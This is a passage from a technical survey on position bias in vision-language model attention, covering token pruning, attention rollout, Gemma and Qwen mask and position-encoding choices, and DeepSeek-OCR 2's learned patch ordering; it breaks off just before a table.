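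In *Attention Debiasing for Token Pruning in Vision–Language Models*, Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2025) tried the same change in another model, LLaVA-1.5-7B. Leaving RoPE out of FastV's ranking lowered the average score over ten tests from 59.6 to 58.4. They argue that decoders favour recent tokens partly because of their training, and that changing the position encoding can't undo this. Their result is stronger evidence against this remedy than against RoPE as a cause of the bias towards the bottom of the image. The decoder learned its queries and keys with RoPE, so leaving it out may remove the bias but harm the ranking in other ways. In Xing and colleagues' measurements of the first layer, the bias did disappear without RoPE.

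Zhao and colleagues instead estimate the effect of position from data. They treat the attention on image token i as a position effect multiplied by a content effect, fit a curve to the first over many images, and divide by it:

$$f(x) = \mu e^{\sigma x}, \qquad \hat a_i = \frac{a_i}{f(i/L)}$$

Here L is the number of image tokens, so x runs from about 0 at the top left to 1 at the bottom right, and σ measures the strength of the tilt. For FastV on the question-answering test VQAv2, σ was 0.91, so the last patch received about e^0.91 ≈ 2.5 times as much attention as the first. The same curve fitted to how often FastV kept each token gave a σ of 2.56, a factor of about 13, because the cut-off for keeping tokens amplifies the tilt in attention. After the correction, the two values were −0.01 and −0.10.

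Dividing by the fitted curve raised the ten-test average from 59.6 to 61.7, while dividing by the average attention at each position raised it only to 59.8. Zhao and colleagues call the plain average noisy. The smaller gain may also be because subjects tend to be near the middle of a photograph. The average map would then contain a useful preference for content as well as the position bias, and dividing by it would remove both.

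Their second correction concerns padding, the blank strips that LLaVA-1.5 adds to make a picture square. Padding tokens attract a lot of attention and have the large activations typical of visual sinks, so Zhao and colleagues set these tokens' scores to zero. On three tests where they separated the two corrections, FastV averaged 62.0 without either, 64.0 with the curve alone, 64.2 with the padding correction alone and 64.6 with both. The gains overlap heavily, although Zhao and colleagues describe the corrections as complementary. A landscape photograph has padding along its bottom edge as well as its top, so padding probably explains part of the apparent preference for late positions. It can't explain all of it, because FastV also favoured the lower part of square images, which need no padding.

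*ASAP* also attributes this bias to RoPE, but changes the causal mask instead. When it ranks tokens, it lets each image token attend to later ones by replacing −∞ in the mask with ln λ_j, which multiplies the weight on a later token j by λ_j before normalization. The factor is at most 1 and increases with the token's salience, the sum of the raw attention scores it receives from all image tokens. With LLaVA-1.5-7B and about 128 image tokens, this method scored 56.28 on TextVQA, compared with 53.05 for FastV. Merging similar tokens and using the freed places for other tokens raised the score to 57.41.

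The gain doesn't show that the mask caused the tilt. Changing which image tokens can attend to each other doesn't change their distances to the question. The salience score could reduce the tilt by itself, because its queries are spread over the whole image and on average are as far from the first patch as from the last. The FastV baseline also looks low. Zhao and colleagues measured 56.9 on TextVQA for uncorrected FastV with the same model and 128 tokens, half a point below ASAP's best result.

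| Correction | Source | Measure | FastV | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection within windows | Wen and colleagues | Share of full score (%), 64 tokens | 78.2 | 87.2 |
| No RoPE in the ranking | Endo and colleagues | Locating objects | 5.9 | 16.7 |
| No RoPE in the ranking | Zhao and colleagues | Average of ten tests | 59.6 | 58.4 |
| Fitted curve | Zhao and colleagues | Average of ten tests | 59.6 | 61.7 |
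| Fitted curve and no padding | Zhao and colleagues | Average of ten tests | 59.6 | 62.5 |
| Looser mask in the ranking | *ASAP* | TextVQA | 53.05 | 56.28 |
| Looser mask, merging and refilling | *ASAP* | TextVQA | 53.05 | 57.41 |

Without pruning, LLaVA-1.5-7B averages 63.1 on the ten tests, so the curve and the padding fix together recover most of what FastV lost. But neither Zhao and colleagues nor *ASAP* compared the corrected rankings with random selection, so some of the gains may come from covering the image more evenly rather than from identifying relevant patches better.

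### Why sums over tokens favour the top

The direction of the tilt depends on which tokens' attention the map shows. Chen and colleagues describe FastV's score as the average attention that a token receives from all other tokens, while Wen and colleagues and Endo and colleagues describe it as the attention from the last token alone. The last token can attend to every patch, but most patches can't, so including them in the average shifts the map towards the top of the image.

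To see how strong this pull is, number the patches from 1 to N, leave out the text, and suppose that every patch spreads its attention evenly over the patches it can see. Patch i sees i patches and gives each a weight of 1/i. Patch j is visible to itself and all later patches, so it receives a total of

$$c_j = \sum_{i=j}^{N} \frac{1}{i}$$

On a 3×3 image, the totals are:

```
2.83  1.83  1.33
1.00  0.75  0.55
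0.38  0.24  0.11
```

The first patch receives 25 times as much attention as the last, although the calculation does not use the image's content. With 576 patches, the first receives 6.93 and the last 0.0017, a ratio of about 4,000. A pruning method that ranked patches by the total attention they receive and kept the highest 144 would keep the top six rows.

Text before the image weakens the effect but doesn't remove it. If 35 system-prompt tokens come first and also receive an even share of attention, the first patch still receives a total of 2.85 from the image patches, and the last receives 0.0016. The effect disappears under bidirectional image attention, because each of the 576 patches receives 1/576 from every patch, for a total of 1.

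Dividing each sum by the number of patches that can see patch j is not enough. The first patch would still score seven times as high as the last, because the early patches that attend to it have few others to choose from. A full correction also multiplies each weight by the number of patches that the attending patch can see:

$$r_j = \frac{1}{N-j+1}\sum_{i=j}^{N} i\,a_{ij}$$

With even attention, r_j is 1 for every patch, so a value of 2 means twice the attention expected from the mask alone. If s tokens come before the image, the factor i becomes s + i.

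### Attention rollout under a causal mask

Multiplying attention across layers strengthens the pull towards the top. Attention rollout, a method that Abnar and Zuidema (2020) proposed in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, does this to estimate how much of each input token reaches a later state. It is a form of attribution, meaning any method that assigns parts of the input a share in the output. Each layer adds its attention output to the existing state, so rollout gives half the weight to a token's own earlier state and half to the attention weights W:

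$$\tilde A = A^{(L)}A^{(L-1)}\cdots A^{(1)}, \qquad A^{(t)} = \tfrac12 I + \tfrac12 W^{(t)}$$

The product adds up all the paths from an input token to the final state, and multiplies the weights along each path.

Suppose a question token in layer 2 attends evenly to the nine patches of a 3×3 image, and in layer 1 each patch attended evenly to itself and the patches before it. Tracing the attention back to the input gives patch j a share of c_j/9, where c_j is the total attention it receives from the patches in layer 1. This share is 31% for the first patch and 1% for the last. If half of each patch's weight in layer 1 goes to its own state, as in attention rollout, the shares are 21% and 6%. An attention map taken directly from layer 2 would show all nine patches as equal.

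Abnar and Zuidema warned that rollout in a decoder would favour the first tokens, and advised users to normalize beforehand for how many tokens each token can attend to. Their tests used models without a causal mask.

*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* proves that if the calculation uses attention alone and leaves out the earlier states, the first token's share approaches 100% as the number of layers grows, even with a sliding window. If all tokens of a prefix can attend to each other, as under a prefix-LM mask, each of them keeps some share. In LLaVA the first token belongs to the system prompt, so a rollout of this kind would move attention away from the whole image as well as favouring its top rows.

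Trained decoders don't behave like this. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, explain the gap by measuring how much attention changes a token's state in each layer. If X_t is the state after layer t and U_t is the attention output that the layer added, they set

$$\lambda_t = \frac{\lVert X_t\rVert + \lVert U_t\rVert - \lVert X_{t-1}\rVert}{2\,\lVert X_t\rVert}$$

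and use λ_t for the attention weights and 1 − λ_t for the earlier state, instead of one half for each. The choice matters a great deal. After one layer of even attention over 576 patches, a λ of 0.5 gives the first patch 7.9 times the share of the last. With a λ of 0.1, the ratio is only 1.8.

Their theory separates three factors that affect how much each token influences the final one. The causal mask shifts influence towards early tokens. Stronger carry-over of earlier states shifts it towards recent tokens, as does a position encoding that favours short distances. Together, these factors often produce a U-shaped curve, with the least influence in the middle of the sequence.

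They compared these predictions with the measured influence of each input position in ten text models on up to three collections of text, for a total of 30 comparisons. The error is the average distance that influence would have to move to turn the predicted curve into the measured one, as a fraction of the sequence length. It was 0.62 for attention alone, 0.60 when a token's own state was added with rollout's fixed weight of one half, and 0.09 when it was added with the measured weights. Adding a token's own state therefore helps little unless its weight is about right.

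This is the most thorough account of position bias under a causal mask among these studies, but it predicts an average profile, not which tokens mattered for a particular answer. Herasimchyk and colleagues also tested only text. In LLaVA, the image lies between the system prompt and the question, so its patches might fall near the lowest point of the U. Their exact position would then determine whether the top or bottom rows of the image have more influence.

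### Where a token's content comes from

Even without position bias, an attention map shows which tokens the model attended to, not which parts of the image it used. The encoder and the earlier decoder layers pass content between patches, so a high weight on the bottom-right patch could mean that the model used something in the top left.

Endo and colleagues tested whether such transfers explained FastV's good scores. They recorded which tokens FastV kept, then reran the model with all the others deleted before the decoder, so the kept tokens could not receive information from them there. Scores hardly changed on any benchmark, so the late tokens had gathered little in the first three layers that was useful for the benchmarks. The experiment doesn't cover later layers, or what the kept tokens had already received in the encoder.

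Merlo, Takmaz and colleagues (2025) take the encoder's mixing into account in *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)*, a study of how models name objects that don't fit their surroundings. Their map for LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B replaces each image token j with a map V_j of the encoder attention associated with it, weighted by the decoder attention â_j on that token:

$$M = \sum_j \hat a_j V_j$$

They also remove attention to the start token and subtract the dataset's average map from the encoder's maps. They do not correct the decoder's attention in this way, so any preference for late tokens remains.

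This matters little for their main comparison, in which different objects appear at the same place in the same scene. Position therefore can't explain why the model attended more to objects that fitted the scene poorly. Merlo and colleagues also found that the model attended more to an object when it named the object correctly. Position could contribute to this result, since objects in some parts of the image may both receive more attention and be easier to name.

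### Attention compared with erasure and gradients

Erasure methods remove part of the input and measure how much the probability of the answer changes. Gradient methods calculate how strongly that probability responds to a very small change in each input vector. Herasimchyk and colleagues use

$$g_j = \left\lVert \frac{\partial P(y)}{\partial e_j} \right\rVert$$

where e_j is the input vector of token j and y is the predicted next token. Both methods follow the whole computation, including the value vectors and the feed-forward layers. Attention weights leave these out, which is one reason they overrate visual sinks.

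Abnar and Zuidema compared attention weights with rollout on a six-layer text model that predicts whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. For 2,000 sentences, they ranked the words by each method and by the effect of blanking out each word, then measured the correlation between the rankings, where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relation. The correlation for attention weights was 0.69 in the first layer, −0.11 in the third and 0.29 in the last, where rollout reached 0.71. When they used gradients instead of blanking, the last-layer correlations were 0.46 for attention weights and 0.54 for rollout. In a larger pretrained model, DistilBERT, the correlation with gradients was at most 0.14 for either method, so rollout's advantage on the small model may not hold for other models.

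Erasure and gradients also have weaknesses. Blanking out one patch may change nothing if its neighbours hold the same content, and a picture with a grey hole is unlike most training images. Erasing patches one at a time also takes 576 runs in LLaVA-1.5. Gradients need only one backward pass, but they describe only the effect of very small changes to the input.

Neither method removes position bias from the model, nor should it. If a decoder relies more on late tokens, an accurate attribution will show that, as the U-shaped curves in text models do. A correction such as the fitted curve instead identifies patches that receive more attention than their position predicts. This is useful for choosing which tokens to keep, but it can hide a bias that affects the model's answers.

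### Checking an attention map

Before interpreting an attention map, a reader can check which tokens' attention it shows and how it combines layers. Repeating the map's calculation with attention spread evenly over the visible tokens gives the pattern that the causal mask alone produces. This pattern is flat for a map from the last text token in one layer, so any tilt in such a map comes from the model, but it is steep for a sum over image tokens or a rollout, where only departures from the pattern are informative.

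Averaging the attention maps of a few hundred unrelated images, with the padding marked, shows where the model attends regardless of content. If the map for one image looks much like this average, it provides little information about that image. Asking a different question about the same image tests whether the map depends on the question.

Turning the picture upside down tests for a vertical position bias in attention. A hotspot that reflects content should move with the object, while one that reflects position should stay at the bottom. Mirroring left to right is a much weaker test because it leaves every patch in its row. Models can be less accurate on upside-down pictures, so it helps to check that the answer stays the same, or to paste the object higher up instead.

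To test whether a highlighted region matters, one can erase it and see whether the answer's probability changes more than when the same number of random patches are erased from the same rows. Using the same rows keeps position roughly equal. It helps to run the test both by covering the pixels before the image is encoded and by deleting the image tokens afterward. If deleting the tokens changes the answer but covering the corresponding pixels doesn't, the tokens probably held information from elsewhere in the image.

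## Gemma and Qwen: two-way image attention and two-axis positions

The tilt in LLaVA's attention maps could come from the decoder's causal mask or its one-axis position numbers. Google's Gemma 3 drops the causal mask within an image, so the image's tokens attend to each other in both directions, but it still numbers them in raster order. Alibaba's Qwen2-VL keeps the causal mask but numbers image tokens by row and column.

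The families also differ in size, training data and encoders, so comparing their scores would show little about either change. Ablations are better evidence, as is an accident in which serving software ran Gemma 3 with the wrong mask.

### Gemma 3 and PaliGemma

Gemma 3 turns every image into 256 tokens (Gu, Sie and colleagues, 2026, *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models*). Its bidirectional image attention applies only within a single image. If a prompt contains two photographs, tokens of the second can attend to tokens of the first, but not vice versa.

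PaliGemma's prefix-LM mask also lets image tokens attend to the question. Its developers tested this choice by making the mask causal in two steps. They first made the prompt causal, so image tokens could still attend to each other in both directions but not to the prompt. This is essentially Gemma 3's mask. They then made the image tokens causal too. Both versions worked, but clearly less well than the prefix-LM mask.

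The PaliGemma paper attributes the advantage to letting image tokens take the question into account from the start. The first step supports this, because it lowered scores without changing attention among patches. But it also stopped prompt tokens from attending to later prompt tokens, which may have caused some of the drop.

Gemma 3 is a chat model, which may be why it doesn't use the better-scoring prefix-LM mask. That mask needs a fixed boundary between input and output, but in a conversation each answer becomes part of the input for the next one.

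Image tokens can be useful without access to the question. Gu and colleagues trained a small gate that deletes image tokens after the fifth layer, and tried it in Gemma 3 and in T5Gemma 2, a related model whose image tokens can attend to the question. With 80% of image tokens deleted, the gate beat an adapted FastV in both:

| Test | T5Gemma 2, FastV | T5Gemma 2, gate | Gemma 3, FastV | Gemma 3, gate |
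|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChartQA | 51.8 | 63.0 | 62.2 | 68.8 |
| TextVQA | 63.3 | 67.8 | 71.2 | 75.1 |

The gate in Gemma 3 had to choose tokens without access to the user's question. It could still learn what kind of content a task usually needs, such as labels and bar ends in charts, because Gu and colleagues fine-tuned a separate model for each of these tests. The gate's advantage over FastV was larger in T5Gemma 2, but that model is also smaller and has a separate encoder for the prompt, so the difference can't be attributed to the gate's access to the question.

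### Gemma 4 at each size

The decoder's attention mask for image tokens varies across Gemma 4 models. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* describes two-way attention in the vision encoders but doesn't state which mask the decoders apply to image tokens. According to the documentation of SGLang, a program for running language models on servers, the two smallest models, E2B and E4B, use causal attention for image tokens. In the 12B, 26B-A4B and 31B models, image tokens attend in both directions within each image, but only in the sliding-window layers. The full-attention layers are causal.

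Two other software projects are consistent with parts of this account. In Hugging Face's *Gemma4 Unified* (2026), the documentation for the 12B model, the setting that controls two-way attention defaults to "vision", which means that image tokens attend in both directions and text tokens attend causally. vLLM, another serving program, has code to identify the full-attention layers and remove two-way attention there.

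Keeping those layers causal probably does little harm. Five of every six layers in the larger models use a sliding window, so the first image token can receive information from later tokens in the first few layers and carry it into the causal layers. In the 12B model, Harwath and colleagues found that roughly the first 12 layers act as a vision encoder. At the five-to-one ratio, ten of those 12 are two-way.

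The 12B model has the most to gain from two-way attention because it has no vision encoder. It cuts an image into blocks of 48 × 48 pixels, and a linear map turns each block's 6,912 colour values into one image token. The model then adds a learned vector for the block's column and another for its row. E2B and E4B have a 150-million-parameter encoder, which already lets all patches attend to each other. This may be why Google left these two models causal, although the report gives no reason. Their simpler mask would also suit phones, where special attention code is harder to support.

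Two-way attention in the decoder doesn't replace everything an encoder does. The table gives scores on InfographicVQA, which asks about text-heavy graphics, at two limits on the number of image tokens:

| Model | Vision encoder | Up to 1,120 tokens | Up to 280 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31B | 550 million parameters | 92.0 | 82.8 |
| 26B-A4B | 550 million parameters | 89.3 | 77.8 |
| 12B | None | 88.4 | 58.7 |
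| E4B | 150 million parameters | 70.0 | 54.8 |

The 12B model nearly matches the 26B-A4B at the higher limit, but its score falls by almost 30 points at the lower one, where it is not far ahead of E4B. The models with encoders cut the image into 16-pixel patches, let the patches attend to each other and then merge every nine into one image token. The 12B model merges the patches first, so attention between them starts at a coarser level regardless of the mask. This seems a likely reason for the large drop, though the models differ in other ways too.

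Gemma 4's decoders still encode position along one axis. The sliding-window layers use ordinary RoPE. The full-attention layers use p-RoPE, a variant proposed by Barbero and colleagues that rotates only the highest-frequency pairs of dimensions. Here that is a quarter of the pairs, and the rest carry no position information. The decoder therefore gets a patch's row and column only from the contents of the image tokens.

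Gemma 4 models have visual sinks whether their image attention is causal or two-way. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* found strong ones in the sliding-window layers of the causal E2B and E4B and the two-way 12B.

### Gemma 3 with the wrong mask

Until February 2026, SGLang ran Gemma 3 with a causal mask over image tokens, although Google had trained the model with a two-way one. zzhbrr (2025), a contributor who corrected this in *[Feature] Support bidirectional attention for Gemma-3*, measured the model before and after, apparently in its 4-billion-parameter version:

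| Test | Causal mask | Two-way mask | Hugging Face's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChartQA, all questions | 39.3 | 52.4 | 50.8 |
| ChartQA, written by people | 26.1 | 32.7 | 30.8 |
| ChartQA, generated by a program | 52.4 | 72.0 | 70.8 |
| MMMU | 37.2 | 38.7 | 40.0 |
| MME, perception (points) | 1168 | 1224 | – |
| MME, cognition (points) | 350 | 361 | – |

Hugging Face's version, which already used the two-way mask, served as a reference. The last two columns agree, which is good evidence that the correction worked.

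This experiment reverses that of Pei and colleagues, who removed the causal mask from models trained with one. Both measure how much a mismatch between training and use hurts performance. A Gemma trained with a causal mask from the start would have learned to compensate for it, and might read charts nearly as well. But the 13-point loss on ChartQA shows that Gemma 3's decoder relies heavily on attention to later patches, even though its encoder has already let every patch attend to every other.

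The drop in scores also depends on the task. The score on MMMU, where many questions require college-level knowledge, fell by only 1.5 points. In the 27-billion-parameter model, a second contributor measured 52.8% with the causal mask and 53.7% with the two-way one, a difference of eight questions out of 900. In NEO's small models, two-way attention also produced some of its largest gains on charts.

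Anyone who tested Gemma 3 through SGLang before the correction may have measured an impaired version of the model, and would have been most likely to notice the problem on charts.

### What two-way attention costs in practice

Under causal attention, a token's state never changes once the model has computed it, so serving programs can cut a long prompt anywhere, process one chunk, store its keys and values, and continue later. This is called chunked prefill, and it keeps one user's long prompt from delaying other users' requests.

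Two-way attention breaks this inside an image. The first image token's new state depends on the last image token, so the program has to process all of an image's tokens in the same chunk. zzhbrr's correction therefore required users to turn off chunked prefill.

The mask itself can also take up a lot of memory. A causal mask needs no storage, because a rule ("no later tokens") defines it. zzhbrr's version stored an explicit table with an entry for every pair of tokens, which for Gemma 3's full context of 128,000 tokens comes to

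$$\frac{128{,}000^2}{1024^3} \approx 15.3 \text{ GB}$$

at one byte per entry. This ruled out CUDA Graphs, a way of speeding up Nvidia chips by recording a series of operations and replaying it, because the program would have had to reserve the memory for the table in advance. Nearly all of the table is redundant. The block in which an image's tokens meet each other has 256 × 256 = 65,536 entries, and a specialized program would need only the first and last position of each image.

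At first, the fast attention routines available to vLLM couldn't handle Gemma 3's attention pattern, so vLLM temporarily used a plain implementation for prompts with images and kept the fast one for text-only prompts. danieldk (2025) fixed a similar problem elsewhere by passing a custom mask to a faster routine, so image prompts no longer needed a slow one. Almost all of the slowdown occurs while the model reads the prompt, because both masks treat answer tokens the same way.

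Some routines still fall back to causal attention. According to SGLang's documentation, its default routine on Nvidia's Blackwell chips is the fastest for text but treats Gemma 4's image tokens causally, so users who send images have to select another. On Intel graphics chips, two-way attention works only if the longest sequence in a batch fits within 1,024 tokens. Otherwise every image in the batch gets causal attention, so a short request with an image can lose two-way attention when the server batches it with someone else's long prompt. The same picture and question may then get a different answer. Nobody has reported how much accuracy Gemma 4 loses this way, but the results for Gemma 3 suggest checking charts and documents first.

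Gemma's mask differs from PaliGemma's more in caching than in speed. If a user asks several questions about one photograph, a program using Gemma's mask can store the image's keys and values once and reuse them, as long as everything before the image stays the same. Causal image attention also allows this, because in both cases the question can't affect the image tokens. Under PaliGemma's prefix-LM mask, the states of all the image tokens depend on the question, so the program has to recompute them for each new one.

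### Three position numbers for every token

Qwen2-VL leaves the mask alone, which avoids these costs, and changes the position numbers instead. Its multimodal rotary encoding, M-RoPE, gives every token a triple of positions for time, height and width. A text token at position p gets the same number three times. If an image starts at position s, the token in row r and column c gets a constant time and its own height and width:

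$$\text{text: } (p,\,p,\,p), \qquad \text{image: } (s,\; s+r,\; s+c)$$

In a video, the time number increases from frame to frame. Text after an image starts at one more than the largest number used so far. For a 24 × 24 grid of image tokens starting at position s, the largest number is s + 23, so the next text token has position s + 24 on all three axes. In raster numbering, it would have position s + 576.

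| Image token | Index | Distance to the next text token, raster | Distance with M-RoPE (time, height, width) | Image tokens it can attend to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 0 | 576 | 24, 24, 24 | 1 |
| Top right | 23 | 553 | 24, 24, 1 | 24 |
| Row 10, column 12 | 252 | 324 | 24, 14, 12 | 253 |
| Bottom left | 552 | 24 | 24, 1, 24 | 553 |
| Bottom right | 575 | 1 | 24, 1, 1 | 576 |

The first image token is now 24 steps from the text on each spatial axis, instead of 576 positions away, and the last is still one step away. Distances inside the image also match the picture better. The token directly above token 252 is one step away in height, whereas raster numbering puts it 24 positions back. Tokens 23 and 24, which raster numbering treats as neighbours although they are at opposite edges of the picture, are now 23 columns apart.

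The last column of the table is the same as for LLaVA. The top-left token still can't attend to any other part of the image, and the token directly below it comes later in the sequence. M-RoPE can only change how strongly a token attends to the tokens that the causal mask allows.

The new numbering also breaks the fixed relation between visibility and distance that makes LLaVA hard to study. The top-right and bottom-left tokens have the same two spatial distances to the text, with the axes swapped, but the top-right token can attend to 24 image tokens and the bottom-left to 553. Comparing such pairs would be a natural test of the mask, although the comparison isn't clean in Qwen2.5-VL because its height and width numbers rotate the vectors at different speeds. On the nine-cell probe, the 7B version scored 2.5 points higher at the bottom left than at the top right, but the 32B version scored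 about the same in both.

### Why Qwen3-VL interleaves the axes

Each attention head in Qwen2-VL's decoder has 64 pairs of numbers for RoPE to rotate. M-RoPE assigns every pair to one axis, and the angle between two tokens in pair i is

$$\phi_i = \theta_i\,\Delta_{a(i)}, \qquad \theta_i = b^{-i/64}, \qquad i = 0, \dots, 63$$

where a(i) is the pair's axis, Δ is the distance between the tokens on that axis, and the base b is one million. Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL give the axes consecutive blocks of pairs. Qwen3-VL deals them out in turn (time, height, width, time, height, width and so on), with the last four pairs going to time, and raises the base to five million.

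| Axis | Pairs in Qwen2-VL | Radians per step, fastest to slowest | Pairs in Qwen3-VL | Radians per step, fastest to slowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0–15 | 1 to 0.039 | 0, 3, …, 57 and 60–63 | 1 to 0.0000003 |
| Height | 16–39 | 0.032 to 0.0002 | 1, 4, …, 58 | 0.79 to 0.0000008 |
| Width | 40–63 | 0.0002 to 0.000001 | 2, 5, …, 59 | 0.62 to 0.0000007 |

Qwen3-VL's developers made the change because the blocks gave each axis a different range of rotation speeds, which later studies had linked to weaker results on long videos. Even the slowest time pair in Qwen2-VL completes a full turn after about 160 steps, so no time pair can represent a longer span without ambiguity.

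For still images, the problem is that the width rotations are very small. Moving one column to the left turns Qwen2-VL's fastest width pair by 0.00018 radians, about a hundredth of a degree, whereas raster numbering turned the fastest pair by a full radian. M-RoPE gives every image token a column number, but Qwen2-VL's attention scores hardly depend on it, which fits the mirror tests on Qwen2.5-VL.

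Interleaving raises the largest angle between horizontal neighbours to about 35 degrees (0.62 radians) and between vertical neighbours to 45 degrees. Each axis also has slowly rotating pairs, which can represent long distances. The way pairs are divided among the axes doesn't affect text, because a text token's three position numbers are equal, so M-RoPE reduces to ordinary RoPE. A decoder trained on text can therefore adopt either arrangement without relearning how to process text.

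### Changing the mask and the positions together

In Qwen2-VL's experiments, M-RoPE gave better results than one-axis RoPE, particularly on video. The comparison doesn't show whether the gain came from the separate axes or from bringing the image closer to the text, since M-RoPE does both. The effect of interleaving is also hard to judge by comparing Qwen3-VL with Qwen2.5-VL, because Qwen3-VL has a new vision encoder and feeds features from several encoder layers into the decoder.

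Diao and colleagues varied both parts of the design in their experiment on NEO. Combining bidirectional image attention with separate position axes for height and width raised the average score by 4.9 points, while the effects of the two changes made separately add up to 1.9 points.

Gemma 3 uses two-way image attention and Qwen3-VL uses two-axis positions, but neither uses both. In NEO, neither change helped much without the other, which suggests that both families may benefit from combining them, most of all on charts and text. But NEO has no vision encoder, and the test models were small. The comparisons that trained models with an encoder, by Wu and colleagues and in LLaViT, changed the attention mask but kept one-axis positions, so they would have missed an effect that requires both changes.

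The result matters most for Gemma 4's 12B model, which resembles NEO's case with one-axis positions and two-way attention. The Gemma model has no encoder, uses two-way attention in most layers and adds row and column positions only at the input. Adding height and width to its rotary encoding would be an obvious experiment.

### What released models use

Open-weight models have not settled on one design:

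| Model | Vision encoder | Attention among image tokens in the decoder | Positions in the decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma | Yes | Two-way, including the prompt | One axis |
| Gemma 3 | Yes | Two-way within an image | One axis |
| Gemma 4 E2B, E4B | Yes | Causal | One axis |
| Gemma 4 12B | No | Two-way in sliding-window layers | One axis |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B, 31B | Yes | Two-way in sliding-window layers | One axis |
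| InternVL3 | Yes | Causal | One axis |
| Qwen2-VL, Qwen2.5-VL | Yes | Causal | Three axes, in blocks |
| Qwen3-VL | Yes | Causal | Three axes, interleaved |
| NEO | No | Two-way within an image | Separate height and width |

Causal masks remain common in models that first pass images through an encoder, while the two encoder-free models in the table use two-way attention. This is consistent with designers regarding the encoder as a substitute for two-way attention, although Gemma 3 and the two largest Gemma 4 models use both.

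Two-way attention is harder to add to Qwen3.5, the 2026 generation of Qwen models. Most of its layers use a form of linear attention, which processes the sequence in order and keeps a fixed-size running summary instead of comparing every pair of tokens. Because these layers have no table of token pairs, there are no entries to unmask for an image. Letting early patches receive information from later ones would require a second pass in the opposite direction or a different patch order.

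## Replacing row order with a learned order

Reordering the patches changes which ones a causal decoder can attend to at each step, even if its mask stays the same. In January 2026, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-OCR 2, a model that turns pictures of pages into text. Its vision encoder is trained to order the content of each image. REOrder, a method from May 2025, instead searches for one patch order that suits a whole dataset.

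### The case against raster order

Wei, Sun and Li (2026), in *DeepSeek-OCR 2*, argue that raster order matches neither how people see nor how complex pages are laid out. People move their eyes according to what they see. Someone tracing a spiral, for example, follows the line, and each glance depends on the one before. Raster order ignores how the parts of an image are connected. On a two-column page, it goes from the first line of the left column to the first line of the right, while a reader would finish the left column first.

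The comparison with human vision is only an analogy, since a bidirectional encoder processes all patches at once and has no scan path. The layout argument is more concrete, because the decoder has to write the text in reading order. But each output token can attend to every image token, so the decoder can move from the bottom of one column to the top of the next even if the image tokens are in raster order. Experiments are needed to determine whether a better order helps in practice.

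### How the encoder works

A network of 80 million parameters first cuts the page into patches of 16 × 16 pixels and merges every 16 patches into one image token. An image W pixels wide and H pixels high gives

$$m = \frac{W \times H}{16^2 \times 16}$$

image tokens, or 256 for a page of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels.

The first DeepSeek-OCR passed these tokens through CLIP. The new model uses a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, and adds as many query tokens as there are image tokens. (These are whole tokens, not the query vectors of the attention formula.) They start as learned vectors that are the same for every page. Image tokens attend to each other in both directions, while each query token attends to all image tokens, itself and the earlier query tokens. With four image tokens (0 to 3) and four query tokens (a to d), the mask is:

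```
    0123abcd
0   xxxx....
1   xxxx....
2   xxxx....
3   xxxx....
a   xxxxx...
b   xxxxxx..
c   xxxxxxx.
d   xxxxxxxx
```

Query token b can access what a has gathered, so it can in principle continue from where a stopped. This is how the encoder is meant to put content into a reading order. Only the outputs for query tokens a to d go to the decoder, which has 3 billion parameters, about 500 million of them active for each token.

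The decoder's causal mask still hides later tokens from earlier ones, but it no longer hides a fixed part of the page, because even query token a has attended to every image token in every encoder layer.

Wei and colleagues use the term "reordering" loosely. Each query token holds a mixture of image tokens, and nothing forces the query tokens to carry each patch exactly once. Training doesn't directly reward any particular order. The model learns to predict the next piece of text, so a reading order would emerge only if it made the text easier to predict. Raster order probably also survives inside the encoder, because Qwen2 uses RoPE and the image tokens enter it row by row.

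The model represents the full view of a page with 256 tokens. For large pages, it adds up to six crops of 768 × 768 pixels with 144 tokens each, for a maximum of 1,120 tokens, compared with 1,156 in the first DeepSeek-OCR. All crops share one set of 144 query tokens and apparently go through the encoder separately. If so, the encoder can reorder content only within a crop or within the full view, and a newspaper column that spans several crops stays divided among them.

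### Scores on documents

The main test was version 1.5 of OmniDocBench, a benchmark of 1,355 pages of nine types, in Chinese and English:

| Measure | DeepSeek-OCR | DeepSeek-OCR 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 87.36 | 91.09 |
| Text error (lower is better) | 0.073 | 0.048 |
| Formulas | 84.14 | 90.31 |
| Tables | 85.25 | 87.75 |
| Reading-order error (lower is better) | 0.085 | 0.057 |

Both errors are edit distances, which count the changes needed to turn the model's output into the reference, divided by length. For reading order, the changes are to blocks of the page, such as paragraphs and headings. If the model swaps two neighbouring blocks on a page of ten, the error is 0.2.

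In DeepSeek's own use, the share of outputs with repetition also fell with DeepSeek-OCR 2, from 6.25% to 4.17% on images from users and from 3.69% to 2.88% on PDF files.

Wei and colleagues take the lower reading-order error as evidence that the encoder arranges tokens well. However, the benchmark measures the order of the text that the decoder writes, not the order of the query tokens. Reading order also doesn't count towards the overall score, which averages text, formulas and tables. Formulas account for more than half of the overall gain, although they have little to do with the order of passages on a page.

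The results by page type don't fit the explanation well either. Reading-order error on magazines only fell from 0.101 to 0.100, although pages with columns and boxes should benefit a lot from a learned order. On newspapers, reading-order error fell from 0.217 to 0.176, but text error rose from 0.131 to 0.139. Wei and colleagues blame the limit on image tokens and a shortage of newspapers in the training data.

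### Was it the order?

The new encoder differs from the old one in much more than order. It has 500 million parameters where CLIP had 300 million, and it was initialized from a language model. Wei and colleagues also changed the mix of text, formula and table pages in training and merged some layout labels. They consider these data changes minor, but the new mix alone could improve results on formulas.

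An ablation could isolate the effect of order by keeping the new encoder but sending the decoder its outputs for the image tokens, in raster order, instead of its outputs for the query tokens. Training both versions on the same data would show what the query tokens add. The paper does not include this ablation. It also does not show which image tokens each query token draws information from, so there is no direct evidence that the query tokens follow a reading order.

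The best available comparison comes from a model that kept the old encoder. Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unlimited OCR Works*, froze the encoder of the first DeepSeek-OCR and retrained only the decoder, on about 2 million new samples. They also restricted each output token to the image, the prompt and the last 128 output tokens. The table gives reading-order errors on OmniDocBench v1.5:

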